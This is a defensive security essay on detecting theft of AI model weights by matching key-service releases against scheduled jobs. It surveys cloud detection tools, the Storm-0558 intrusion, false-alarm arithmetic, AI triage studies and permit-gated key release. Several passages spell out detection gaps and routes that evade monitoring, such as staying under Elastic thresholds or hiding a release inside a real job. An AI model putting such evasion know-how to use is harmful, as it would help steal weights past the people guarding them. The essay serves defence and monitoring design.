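Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, is a well-documented example. According to AWS's *Finding details*, GuardDuty continually updates a profile for each user and for the whole account. The profile includes the networks that requests come from, the software that sends them and how often callers use each operation. GuardDuty labels an operation "frequent" if callers use it daily to weekly, "infrequent" if a few times a month and "rare" if less than once a month.

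A new kind of request doesn't always cause an alert. AWS's 2021 post *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity* explains that GuardDuty's model estimates how probable each request is. It can therefore accept something a user has never done before if it fits the expected pattern. AWS reported that the model cut alerts about unusual account activity by more than half on average, while monitoring far more types of activity. The post doesn't give the share of real intrusions that the model detects.

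The profile contains no information about jobs. A chat service's role may request the chat key thousands of times a day, always from the same network and with the same loading program. The 03:12 release to host B would look like those requests, and the baseline does not show whether any job needed the key then.

### Which tools watch decryptions

The GuardDuty finding (AWS's term for an alert) with the most relevant name is for anomalous credential access. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists four operations for it: `GetPasswordData`, `GetSecretValue`, `BatchGetSecretValue` and `GenerateDbAuthToken`. The list does not include the key service's Decrypt operation, which the machine calls under envelope encryption. If a developer stored a data key as an ordinary secret, `GetSecretValue` would cover its retrieval.

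Seven other findings use the same model to detect different stages of an attack, such as exploring an account, gaining permissions or copying data out. None of them lists Decrypt either, but their lists only give examples, so the omission is weaker evidence. The model does seem to receive Decrypt requests, because AWS logs them as management events, the type of entry these findings use, and the 2021 post includes the key service among those the model tracks. AWS's documentation therefore doesn't establish whether an unusual Decrypt request could cause a finding by itself, and a developer shouldn't count on it.

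Decrypt might still appear as supporting evidence. When GuardDuty reports an unusual request, it also lists other unusual requests that the same caller made around the same time. If an intruder's change to a storage policy triggered a finding, the list might include a Decrypt request made a minute later.

A few findings depend more on the caller than on the operation. GuardDuty can report requests from known malicious addresses, from the anonymity network Tor or from a computer running Kali Linux, a system popular with security testers and attackers. It can also report the use of credentials that Amazon believes are compromised. An intruder working from one of the developer's own hosts would probably avoid the address-based alerts.

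GuardDuty also reports when someone disables a CloudTrail trail, but rates the finding as low severity by default. A developer that relies on the key log should treat this finding as much more serious.

Google's equivalent tool has a similar gap, as none of the default rules listed in Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* is specifically for decryption with Cloud KMS. The rules for unfamiliar operations, locations and software use Admin Activity logs, but Google records decryptions in Data Access logs. A few other rules do use Data Access logs, including one for service-account keys leaked onto the public internet and others for unusual chains of accounts acting on each other's behalf.

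Google treats permission to use Cloud KMS as sensitive. Its cloud security tool can raise an alert if someone grants a Cloud KMS role to an outsider or to a service account that has been inactive for more than 180 days. The alert could warn a developer before a theft, but it wouldn't help if the thief took over an account that already had permission.

For rules beyond the defaults, Google offers templates and suggests exporting logs to its BigQuery database and running recurring queries. A developer could export its job records to the same database and use those queries to check key releases against jobs.

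Elastic publishes detection rules for several clouds. One of them, *AWS KMS Customer Managed Key Disabled or Scheduled for Deletion*, covers AWS's key service. It detects attempts to make a key unusable, but someone stealing a model needs the key to keep working.

### Unusual callers and volumes

Microsoft Defender for Key Vault monitors Azure's key service more directly. Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure Key Vault* includes these alerts:

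| Alert | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Unusual application | An application accesses a vault that it doesn't normally access |
| Unusual user | A user does the same |
| Unusual user-application pair | The combination of user and application is unusual for the vault |
| High volume of operations | A caller performs an unusual number of operations, or a vault receives one |
| Unusual operation pattern | The pattern of operations is unusual for the caller or the vault |
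| Suspicious policy change and secret query | A caller makes an unusual change to the vault's policy and then retrieves a secret |

All six alerts have medium severity, and Microsoft notes for each that the activity may be legitimate. The list omits the thresholds and the time Defender takes to establish a baseline of normal activity, so a developer would have to test the alerts on its own fleet.

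The policy-change alert closely matches the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which an intruder edits an access policy and then uses the new permission to decrypt the weights. The alert depends on the caller retrieving a secret, so it should cover a data key stored as a secret in the vault but might miss an intruder who asks the vault to decrypt a data key stored elsewhere.

Microsoft warns customers not to dismiss an alert just because they recognise the user or application, since the tool is meant to find stolen credentials. It advises them to ask the owner whether the activity was legitimate. The owner of an automated inference service may not know why one of its hundreds of copies loaded the model at 03:12, and would have to check the job records.

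Microsoft also recommends replacing any exposed keys immediately. This works well for a password, because the old one stops giving access. But a thief who has both the data key and a copy of the weights encrypted with it can still decrypt that copy after the key is replaced.

Elastic publishes the full text of its rules, so a developer can check exactly which events they count. *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved* alerts when one user performs at least 10 read operations of at least two different kinds within a calendar minute. It runs every eight minutes and searches the previous nine minutes. Retrieving 50 secrets in a minute wouldn't trigger it unless the user also performed another kind of read operation, such as listing them. A thief who needs only one data key would be far below the threshold.

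Elastic's *Azure Key Vault Unusual Secret Key Usage* rule alerts when a user retrieves something from a vault for the first time in "a certain amount of days". The description doesn't give the number of days. The rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes.

Neither of Elastic's Azure rules covers decrypting data or unwrapping a data key. Both also rely on the user principal name, which identifies a person's account. Microsoft says this name is missing from an alert when an application accessed the vault. The rules therefore seem likely to miss machines loading models, even if the data key is stored as a secret. They might still flag an engineer retrieving a data key by hand for the first time, which would be worth investigating.

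The simplest alert on key use for AWS customers is an alarm on request volume. AWS lets customers track the number of Decrypt requests for each master key, and its anomaly detection estimates a normal range from past use, which customers can widen or narrow. AWS suggests the alarm for catching a misconfigured program that reads too many encrypted files and runs up a bill.

On the hypothetical fleet with 30,000 releases a day, one extra release would not stand out among the training restarts. A volume alarm would be more useful for a research model that has its own master key and loads twice a week, because a third load would be a large change.

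GuardDuty can also detect unusual numbers of file reads from Amazon S3 by comparing them with a caller's past activity. This might reveal someone copying the encrypted weights before requesting the key. But every legitimate load reads the same files, so a single copy could look like a normal load.

### Machine credentials used somewhere else

GuardDuty's closest equivalent to the host condition is a group of findings about stolen machine credentials. GuardDuty raises an alert if a request made with an EC2 instance's temporary credentials comes from outside AWS or from an address belonging to another AWS account. Similar findings cover ECS, one of AWS's container services, and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand.

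Most of these alerts have high severity by default. If the other AWS account is affiliated with the customer's own, the severity drops to medium.

These findings compare accounts and networks, not individual hosts. If an intruder copies host A's credentials to a home laptop and requests the chat key, GuardDuty should raise an alert. If the intruder copies them to host B in the same AWS account, these findings don't apply, but the host condition could still catch the request if the key log shows the true host.

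The findings also don't mention the credentials that pods get through EKS Pod Identity, so developers who use it can't assume that GuardDuty will detect a pod's credentials being used elsewhere.

Harmless network setups can also trigger these alerts. A company may route traffic from several AWS accounts through one central gateway, so that requests seem to come from the gateway's account. AWS recommends suppressing the alerts in that case. The exception should be narrow, because it would also suppress alerts about an intruder whose requests go through the same gateway.

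GuardDuty also starts to treat repeated activity from the same outside host or account as expected, and stops reporting it, without anyone adding an exception. AWS says GuardDuty re-evaluates what it has learned as behaviour changes, but if staff ignore the first few alerts, a thief who keeps using the same machine may stop triggering new ones. A matching rule would report every unmatched release, however many came before it.

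### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. They assume that the baseline tool monitors every key release, which is generous given the gaps in the default rules. The matching program uses the developer's approvals and current pod records.

When demand for the chat service jumps, the autoscaler might start copies on 500 more hosts within ten minutes. A volume alarm would probably go off. The tool could also report 500 unusual callers if each host has its own identity, but not if the hosts share a role, because that caller is already familiar. The matching program finds a pod for every release and raises no alert, as long as the service stays within its approved maximum. If the maximum allowed only 400 more copies, 100 releases would fail to match.

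When the developer launches a new model with its own key and a new service account, neither has any history. A tool that looks for rare callers will probably raise an alert, and the volume alarm has no earlier releases to compare the first ones with. The matching program can work from the first release if someone has already approved the new model. If the approval still lists the old model, every release fails to match until the developer corrects that one record.

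If an intruder requests the new model's key on launch day, while the tool is still building its baseline, the tool may also learn that request as normal.

An intruder on host B uses the chat service's role to request the chat key at 03:12. The baseline tool raises no alert because the role, network, loading program and operation are all familiar, and the daily total of releases rises by only one. The matching program raises an alert because the chat service had no copy on host B.

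| Case | Baseline tool | Matching program |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new hosts (legitimate) | Probably alerts | No alert if the copies are within the approved maximum |
| New model (legitimate) | Probably alerts | No alert if the approval is up to date |
| One extra release (theft) | No alert | Alerts |

Matching would do worse in other cases. Suppose an intruder signs in to a researcher's account from an unfamiliar country and submits a job that loads the model. If the developer considers a job authorised once the scheduler accepts it, the key release matches the intruder's job. A baseline tool that covers the sign-in or the job request might flag the unfamiliar location. It could also report a policy change or a disabled log before any key release. These tools are a useful addition to reconciliation but can't replace it.

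### How the State Department detected Storm-0558

In 2023, the US State Department discovered a major intrusion through an alert it had designed itself. The intruders wanted email rather than model weights, but the department similarly had to find a few illegitimate entries in a log of mostly routine activity. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts that investigated major security incidents.

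The intruders were a group linked to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, which are digital proofs that a user has logged in. With the key, they could forge tokens for consumer email accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the tokens also worked for business and government accounts. The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

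The department's security team had been dealing with suspicious mailbox access for three years. It used the MailItemsAccessed log to list every application that read its mailboxes, set up alerts for anything unusual, and compared each application's activity with a baseline. The team called one of its custom rules "Big Yellow Taxi".

On 15 June 2023 the team noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team classified the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft that day. The department later told the FBI that the access had begun on 13 June, so the team had noticed it within about two days.

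The Commerce Department took much longer to find out. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June, and logs later showed that Storm-0558 had first accessed the department's data 17 days earlier. Microsoft hadn't detected the theft or misuse of its key before the State Department contacted it.

Most of the other victims lacked the necessary log, MailItemsAccessed, because Microsoft offered it only with a premium licence, which few if any of them had bought. Microsoft could switch the log on after the intrusion but couldn't supply entries for earlier activity, because it hadn't collected them. For the same reason, British investigators couldn't check Microsoft's account of the earlier activity. In July 2023, after criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft agreed to provide enhanced logging at no extra charge, according to CIO Dive.

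However, the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it was so large, and that smaller ones would have struggled to do so.

### From mail logs to key logs

A developer that filters key-service events out of its logs could end up in the same position as these victims and might discover the gap only when investigating a theft.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduced the intruders' method of reading email and concluded that it always left MailItemsAccessed entries when the mail log was on. A key log can be equally hard to avoid if every model load needs a new request to the key service.

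The State Department's list of known applications is partway between a learned baseline and reconciliation. It identifies which programs should appear in the log, but not when or why. A similar list for weight keys could catch an unfamiliar program requesting a key. It wouldn't catch the 03:12 release, because that request came from the usual role and loader.

A check closer to reconciliation could have helped Microsoft, whose login system accepted tokens it had never issued. The board recommends that cloud providers record each token when they issue it and check that record when someone uses the token. A forged token would have no matching record, so the provider could refuse it. Google had already redesigned its system to work this way as far as possible. The equivalent for weight keys would be to check for an approved job before releasing the key, which could prevent a theft instead of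 reporting it minutes later.

Microsoft's investigation also became easier after the company revoked the stolen key. None of its own systems still used the key, so any further attempt to sign with it had to be malicious. A developer could get a similarly clear signal from a retired model that has its own master key. If no approved job needs the model, any key release is suspicious, and a simple alarm with a threshold of zero would catch it.

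The board found that Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when the group had stolen the signing key. It recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the entries for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For weight keys, a developer would need to keep the job records for just as long. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a suspicious release from 18 months ago couldn't tell whether it matched a scheduled job.

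Storm-0558 had to keep returning to Microsoft's servers to read more email, and each visit created new log entries, which gave the State Department more chances to detect the intrusion than an AI developer might have. A thief with the encrypted weights needs the data key only once and can then run the model on their own machines. The developer may have only one log entry to investigate, and its staff would have to take that alert as seriously as the State Department took its own, even after a series of false alarms.

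## False alarms and missed releases in numbers

Almost every key release is legitimate, so even a check that is rarely wrong about any one release will raise far more false alarms than real ones. A developer could see a very long series of false alarms before a real theft.

### The chance that an alert is real

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this problem to computer security. It starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags about 10,000 who are healthy. Somebody who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate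 fallacy.

For key releases, the same reasoning (Bayes' theorem) gives this formula:

chance that an alert is real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

- *p* is the share of all releases that are thefts
- *d* is the detection rate, or the chance that a theft raises an alert
- *f* is the false alarm rate, or the share of legitimate releases that raise an alert

The hypothetical fleet with 30,000 releases a day has 10.95 million a year. Suppose that 0.1% of them are legitimate but match no job. That makes 30 false alerts a day, or 10,950 a year. Suppose also that one theft a year matches no job, and that the program has a 90% chance of flagging it, because the log entry may be missing. On average the program then raises 0.9 real alerts a year, so about one alert in 12,000 is real. (These rates are invented.)

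For one alert in ten to be real, the program could raise only about eight false alerts a year. That would require the share of legitimate releases with no matching scheduled job to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.35 million.

Detecting more thefts hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. If the program flagged every theft, one alert in 11,000 would be real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would make it one in 1,200. Axelsson found the same for a hypothetical small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

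The theft rate is the least certain of these numbers. If a theft happens once every ten years instead of once a year, only about one alert in 120,000 is real.

A release that raises no alert is almost certainly legitimate, however bad the detector is. A program that never raised an alert would misclassify only one of the year's 10.95 million releases. A year without alerts is therefore very weak evidence that the check works.

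### The case for investigating every alert

The workload is manageable even at odds of one in 12,000. Checking 30 alerts a day at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, or 3,650 hours a year, which is about two full-time jobs. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs about $550,000 a year, less than 1% of the $78 million reportedly spent on computing for GPT-4. A well-funded developer can afford this for a good chance of noticing a stolen model, even if it expects a theft only once a decade.

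Twenty minutes is a plausible time for investigating an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the team that investigates its security alerts. Three analysts there estimated that they needed roughly 8 to 20 minutes for a familiar case and up to an hour for a new kind. Much of the work was finding out which machine was involved and who was using it, as it would be for a key release.

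Many alerts would need no human work, because the program would withdraw them once a late job record completed the match. If late records closed 24 of the 30 alerts, two hours of work a day would remain, and about one in 2,400 of the remaining alerts would be real.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to signals, as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. For key releases the wait should be short, because a thief may need only one request.

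Money can pay for the time to check every alarm, but Axelsson was more worried that operators might still learn to ignore a detector that was nearly always wrong. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security. On the hypothetical fleet, a real alert would arrive about once every 13 months, so an analyst could work for a year without seeing one.

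### How analysts deal with false alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them. Most were what another participant called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected a pattern but the activity was legitimate. Most unmatched key releases would be of this kind. For example, an alert might correctly flag a release with no job on record because an engineer had started the model by hand.

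Some of the survey's participants worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts that received more than 100,000 alerts a day, so 30 a day is a light load. But real threats made up a much larger share of the alerts they investigated, one in 100 according to one participant and one in four according to another.

Some false alarms happened because nobody had told the analysts about a change. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, which sat next to them, didn't know about the tool either. A developer could avoid some unnecessary investigations by telling its security team about launches and maintenance in advance.

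Distrust of alarms may have contributed to the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. However, Alahmadi and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Their own interviewees came from only seven centres, too few to settle the question.

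A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong explanation. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at one European centre six cases based on real alarms. The analysts judged the cases correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. For key releases, an analyst who assumes that host E must have replaced host D might be right nine times and miss a theft the tenth. A developer should therefore require analysts to attach the record that explains the release before they close an alert.

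### AI-assisted triage

AI can help with triage, the first decision on whether an alert deserves further investigation. It is safer to have it gather evidence for a person. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that looks up the machines involved and drafts a report. Analysts used it to close 108 cases, with a median time of 11.5 minutes, including interruptions. The three heaviest users seemed to save 30% to 50% of their time, which would cut the ten hours to between five and seven. But those savings are based on their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and analysts chose which cases to give the assistant. The assistant also once invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from.

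The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports that AI made investigations 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, its partner in the study, sells this kind of product. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports time savings of 22% to 30% and cites a trial in which experts were about 26% slower on one task.

Letting AI dismiss alerts saves more time, but the AI may dismiss an alert about a real theft. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large cloud fleet and attacks that included the theft of model weights. Language models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected.

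On the hypothetical fleet, an AI system that removed 90% of false alerts and 40% of real ones would leave about three alerts a day, or an hour of work. One alert in 2,000 would be real, six times the previous proportion. But the chance of catching the year's theft would fall from 90% to 54%, and saving nine hours of work a day does not justify that risk.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five ways of organising an AI investigation on 1,247 alerts, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One reason they found was that the AI treated an empty search result as if it showed that nothing was wrong. When its searches found no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

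That mistake would be especially harmful in reconciliation, where the missing record is the reason for the alert. An AI system that searched for activity on host B at 03:12 and found nothing might close the alert when it should escalate it.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, with stricter requirements for dismissing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Few of the alerts it sent were false alarms, because 18% of the alerts in the test were attacks. Nearly all of those attacks involved scanning a website, which leaves much more evidence than a single key request.

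Canale limits the AI with a fixed policy that sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts. In the first three simulations, the outcome of 25 detected attacks depended on the AI model Gemini 4, which lost none. It lost four in the next three. For key releases, a similar policy could forbid the AI from closing any alert about the most valuable model, and let it close other alerts only if it finds a record that completes the match.

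Small tests can't establish the error rates a developer would need. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly recognised all 80 harmless alerts and missed three of 55 attacks. On the hypothetical fleet, an AI system could pass on only about one in 1,350 false alerts if one in ten of the alerts it passed on were to be real. A system that passed on one in 100 false alerts would have a 45% chance of correctly recognising all 80 harmless ones in a test of that size. Even a stronger model would need a much larger test to show that its error rate was low enough.

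Asking people to review the AI's dismissals may add little protection. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a study done for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products with 167 analysts who sorted suspicious emails. When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time. Analysts without the AI missed 17% of the same kind of email. A developer that wants an independent check could hide the AI's verdict from the reviewer.

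### How much a matching window hides

A wide matching window can hide an illegitimate release by chance, and a simple calculation shows how often. Suppose somebody requests a key on a random host at a random time. If the program ignores the number of releases, the chance that a window hides the request is the share of host-time that windows cover:

share covered = loads per host per day × window length ÷ 24 hours

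If a host loads a model three times a day and each load has a ten-minute window, the windows cover 30 of the day's 1,440 minutes. An unauthorized key release at a random time therefore has about a 2% chance of falling inside a window and being missed. If the window lasts as long as the job and the host runs an always-on chat service, the chance is close to 100%. These are upper limits, because the key and the caller must match too. They don't apply to a thief who deliberately acts inside a window.

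Counting releases lowers the risk considerably, because a stray release then goes unnoticed only if it falls in the window of a job that never makes its own request. If 6% of jobs never make one, the chance of missing a random release falls to about one in 800 with ten-minute windows, and to about 6% with windows that last as long as the job.

Narrow windows cause false alarms because some legitimate loads are slow. These invented figures show how the trade-off might look on the hypothetical fleet:

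| Window length | Host-time covered | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 6% | 6 |
| 1 hour | 13% | 4 |
| Whole job (always-on) | Nearly 100% | 3 |

Three alerts a day remain even with the widest window, because they have causes unrelated to timing, such as unrecorded emergency runs.

Narrowing the window from ten minutes to five would halve the coverage but add 270 alerts, or 90 hours of work, a day. Widening it from ten minutes to 30 would save eight hours a day. If the program also counts releases, the wider window would raise the chance of missing a random release by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so 30 minutes might be the better choice. Widening it from an hour to the whole job would save 20 minutes of work but reduce protection much more.

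Axelsson describes this kind of trade-off with a ROC curve, a graph of the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Changing the window only moves the check along its curve, but better records can improve both rates at once. For example, if the loading program recorded when it received each load command, the developer could predict key requests more precisely. A five-minute window might then cause no more false alarms than a ten-minute window did before.

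### Grouping and ranking alerts

The 30 false alerts a day are an average, and many could arrive together. If a training run on 3,000 hosts restarts after its approval has expired, it will produce 3,000 unmatched releases within minutes, as many false alerts as the fleet normally produces in 100 days. They share a cause, so the program should show them as a single alert.

Canale groups all alerts about one person, machine or other entity within 24 hours into a "dossier". For key releases, a developer could group alerts about releases that involve the same key, caller and job and fail the same condition. The program must still check every host in the group, because a thief's request could otherwise go unnoticed among the job's own requests. If a job has 3,000 hosts and the group contains 3,001 releases, somebody needs to explain the extra release.

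The developer could rank alerts by model, with its most capable unreleased model at the top and a model it has already published at the bottom, so that people read alerts about the top model first. Suppose two of the 30 daily alerts concern the top model, and nine out of ten thieves want that one. About one in 900 of its alerts would then be real, compared with one in 114,000 of the others. Reading all 30 takes ten hours, so the team might see a real alert within minutes or only at the end of the day, depending on the order.

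In Bono's trial, analysts who used the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from showing them only the emails that the AI flagged as malicious, and the rest came from showing them its verdicts and explanations. But about 12% of the emails in the original sample were malicious, so the gain for key releases could be very different.

Ranking becomes more important as a fleet grows. When Canale made the simulated fleet ten times larger, one system's detection rate at a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32% of attacks. If the hypothetical fleet grew tenfold with the same false alarm rate, it would produce 300 false alerts a day. A team that could still read only 30 alerts a day, chosen at random, would have a one in ten chance of reading any given real alert.

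### Planted test releases

Real thefts are too rare to show how well the check works, so a developer must create its own test cases. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that plants synthetic attacks at random times without telling the analysts. The paper compares the tool to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which tests its detection procedure with artificial signals because nobody knows when a real one will come. In its experiment, 124 students acted as analysts with either a good or a deliberately worse setup, and the planted attacks revealed the difference in performance.

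An authorised tester could request a model's key from a host with no scheduled job for that model. The developer would then check whether the request was logged, whether the program raised an alert, and whether and how quickly an analyst escalated it. The safest target is a decoy model with worthless weights and its own key, stored and labelled like a real one. The tests should also simulate other kinds of theft, such as an extra key release on a host that does have a job for the model, or a ReEncrypt request.

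A few tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the team catches 27 out of 30, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. With 270 out of 300, the range narrows to 86% to 93%.

Tests could also help with the attention problem. With one test a week and a 90% detection rate, about one alert in 230 would need escalating, instead of one in 12,000. But analysts might assume that every suspicious alert is a test. They should treat each one as real until they have made their decision, and only then learn whether it was planted. The tester should register each test in advance in a record that the analysts can't see and nobody can edit later. Otherwise, an insider could steal a key and claim afterwards that the theft was a test.

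The people who wrote the matching rules shouldn't design all the tests, because they will tend to plant the thefts they already had in mind. In Canale's simulation, tuned detection rules caught 85% of attacks of types that existed before the tuning, but only 22% of attacks of types Canale wrote afterwards.

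## Illegitimate releases that match a real job, and tying keys to jobs

The 90% detection rate assumed for the hypothetical fleet covers only thefts that match no job. If half of all thefts matched a job, the program would detect 45% of thefts, whatever matching window the developer chose. A theft could match a job if an intruder controlled the host that runs the job, forged the job's entry, changed the approved software or copied the weights after a proper release.

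### A compromised host running a real job

At 02:04 host A requests the chat key for the job that the scheduler placed there. An intruder who controls host A doesn't have to request anything, because the legitimate program obtains the data key and decrypts the weights. Without an enclave, anyone with full control of the operating system can read both from memory. The request matches the job's key, caller, host and time, and the count condition doesn't help because there is only one request.

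An enclave makes this much harder, but its protection depends on the software inside it. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in a C software development kit that AWS provides for connecting enclaves to the key service. A malicious host could use these vulnerabilities to attack the enclave, so Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid the kit. AWS's getting-started guide still uses a tool from the same code repository.

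Evidence of this kind of theft should come from outside the host, because the intruder could alter the host's local logs. Network equipment can record how much data host A sends and where. Attestation helps less. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an attestation usually covers only what the hardware measured at launch. Whole-instance attestation lets AWS customers verify that a host's configuration shuts out their own administrators, but it wouldn't reveal a break-in an hour later.

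### A job that the intruder created or altered

Checking the host, time and caller doesn't help if the intruder wrote the job's entry, because the intruder chose those values. Requiring approval from an account that can't launch jobs is still the best protection. The developer can also save a copy of each job record at submission and compare it with the current one. If somebody added host B to a job at 03:11, a release to host B at 03:12 is worth investigating even though it matches the current record.

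Another clue is whether the job did any work. An evaluation run normally keeps its GPUs busy and produces results that a research team is waiting for. A job that loads two terabytes of weights and then does nothing may have crashed, but somebody should ask its owner what happened.

Network records could provide a more independent account of which jobs ran. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes using network taps to capture evidence of which workloads ran on AI hardware. The hardware's owner would keep the evidence, and an outside verifier would receive signed hashes, short fingerprints that would expose any later change to it. The proposal is still only a design, and it is meant for parties that don't trust each other. A developer could adapt it by giving the hashes to a security team that the cluster's administrators don't control.

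### Approved software that has been changed

None of the five matching conditions concerns the program that loads the model. If somebody changes the loader so that it also sends the weights elsewhere, its key releases will still match.

A sixth condition could require the software measured at the release to be the version approved for the job. The key log already contains an image digest for enclaves and, according to AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, boot measurements for whole instances. This condition would catch a loader changed after its approval.

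It would miss a change made earlier, because the altered program's measurement would then be the approved one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want developers to harden the systems that build the enclave program. They also describe reproducible builds, in which separate parties build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. An intruder would then have to compromise every party's build or get the change past the source code's reviewers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that high-assurance deployments may need this kind of evidence or an outside audit.

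Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder could also run a retired enclave program with a known flaw if the key service still accepts it. The sixth condition could catch this if each approval had an end date. For example, if the developer retired a loader in March, its digest shouldn't appear in June's log.

### Weights copied after a legitimate release

Sometimes the key release is proper and the theft happens days later. All five conditions are then met, and only later activity can reveal the theft. A limit on outgoing traffic can slow the thief down, since two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. The limit doesn't help against a thief who needs only the data key.

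The matched releases are still useful in an investigation. If a stolen copy turns up and the developer can identify its version, the key log shows which hosts opened that version. This could reduce the number of hosts to examine from 10,000 to 60.

### A permit for each release

Reconciliation compares records after a key has been released, when a thief may already have it. A developer could instead release a key only when a job is due. In the following hypothetical design, the scheduler signs a permit for each load, and a broker (a program in front of the key service) checks it. AWS requires the broker because its key service does not check the attestation fields that could carry a job number.

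1. The scheduler assigns job 8812 to host A and checks it against the developer's approvals.
2. The scheduler signs a permit that names the job, the host and the model. The permit has a serial number and expires after ten minutes.
3. The host receives the permit and passes it to the enclave.
4. The enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
5. The enclave obtains an attestation document containing the challenge, a hash of the permit and a temporary public key. The hardware signs them together.
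6. The broker checks the signatures, the expiry time, the host, the software and the model. It then marks the serial number as used.
7. The broker asks the key service to decrypt the data key, encrypts the result under the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave. It logs the job number beside the key service's request identifier.

For the host check, the broker can use the PCR4 measurement, which is a hash of the host's instance ID, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. The broker can calculate the expected value from the ID in the permit, so the check works even for a host that has just joined the fleet. With whole-instance attestation, however, PCR4 measures the boot manager's code, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, so the broker would need other evidence of the host's identity.

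Confidential AI runs a version of Kubernetes in which the protected environment is usually a whole host, so two pods on that host have the same attestation even if they run different programs. One pod might therefore be able to use the other's permit. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload, so that a pod running a different program, or the same program with different settings, doesn't get the key.

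Confidential AI also assumes that the Kubernetes control plane may be hostile and could issue false identities. Permits carry a similar risk, because an intruder who takes over a scheduler that signs its own permits can sign one for a forged job. It would be safer to move the signing to a separate service that reads the approvals and that the cluster's administrators can't change.

The broker needs strong protection because it briefly holds readable data keys. It should run in an enclave and be the only caller with permission to decrypt. AWS's default key policy undermines this by letting the account's general permission settings grant access to the key. Trail of Bits shows a policy that seems to admit only the root user and one enclave but also admits any role that those settings give access. The developer should remove this route and raise an alert if any caller except the broker decrypts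 a weight key.

### What permits change

With permits in force, the broker refuses the 03:12 release because host B has no permit. It also refuses host E, since the research job's permits name hosts C and D. A second request on host A at 02:09 fails because the job has already used its serial number.

Reconciliation is still needed, but it becomes simpler. Each entry in the key service's log should now match one broker entry, one permit and one job, all linked by exact identifiers. If a thief steals the signing key and forges a permit, the signing service will have no record of issuing it, so the developer needs to compare issued permits with used ones, preferably before each release. Permits are a form of security token, and Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reports on recent official guidance for issuing, checking and revoking tokens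 in cloud systems.

Permits can stop a forged job if the signer checks an independent approval. They do little against other thefts in which the key release matches a job. An intruder on host A can still wait for the real job to load the model, and a genuine permit doesn't prevent somebody from copying the weights later.

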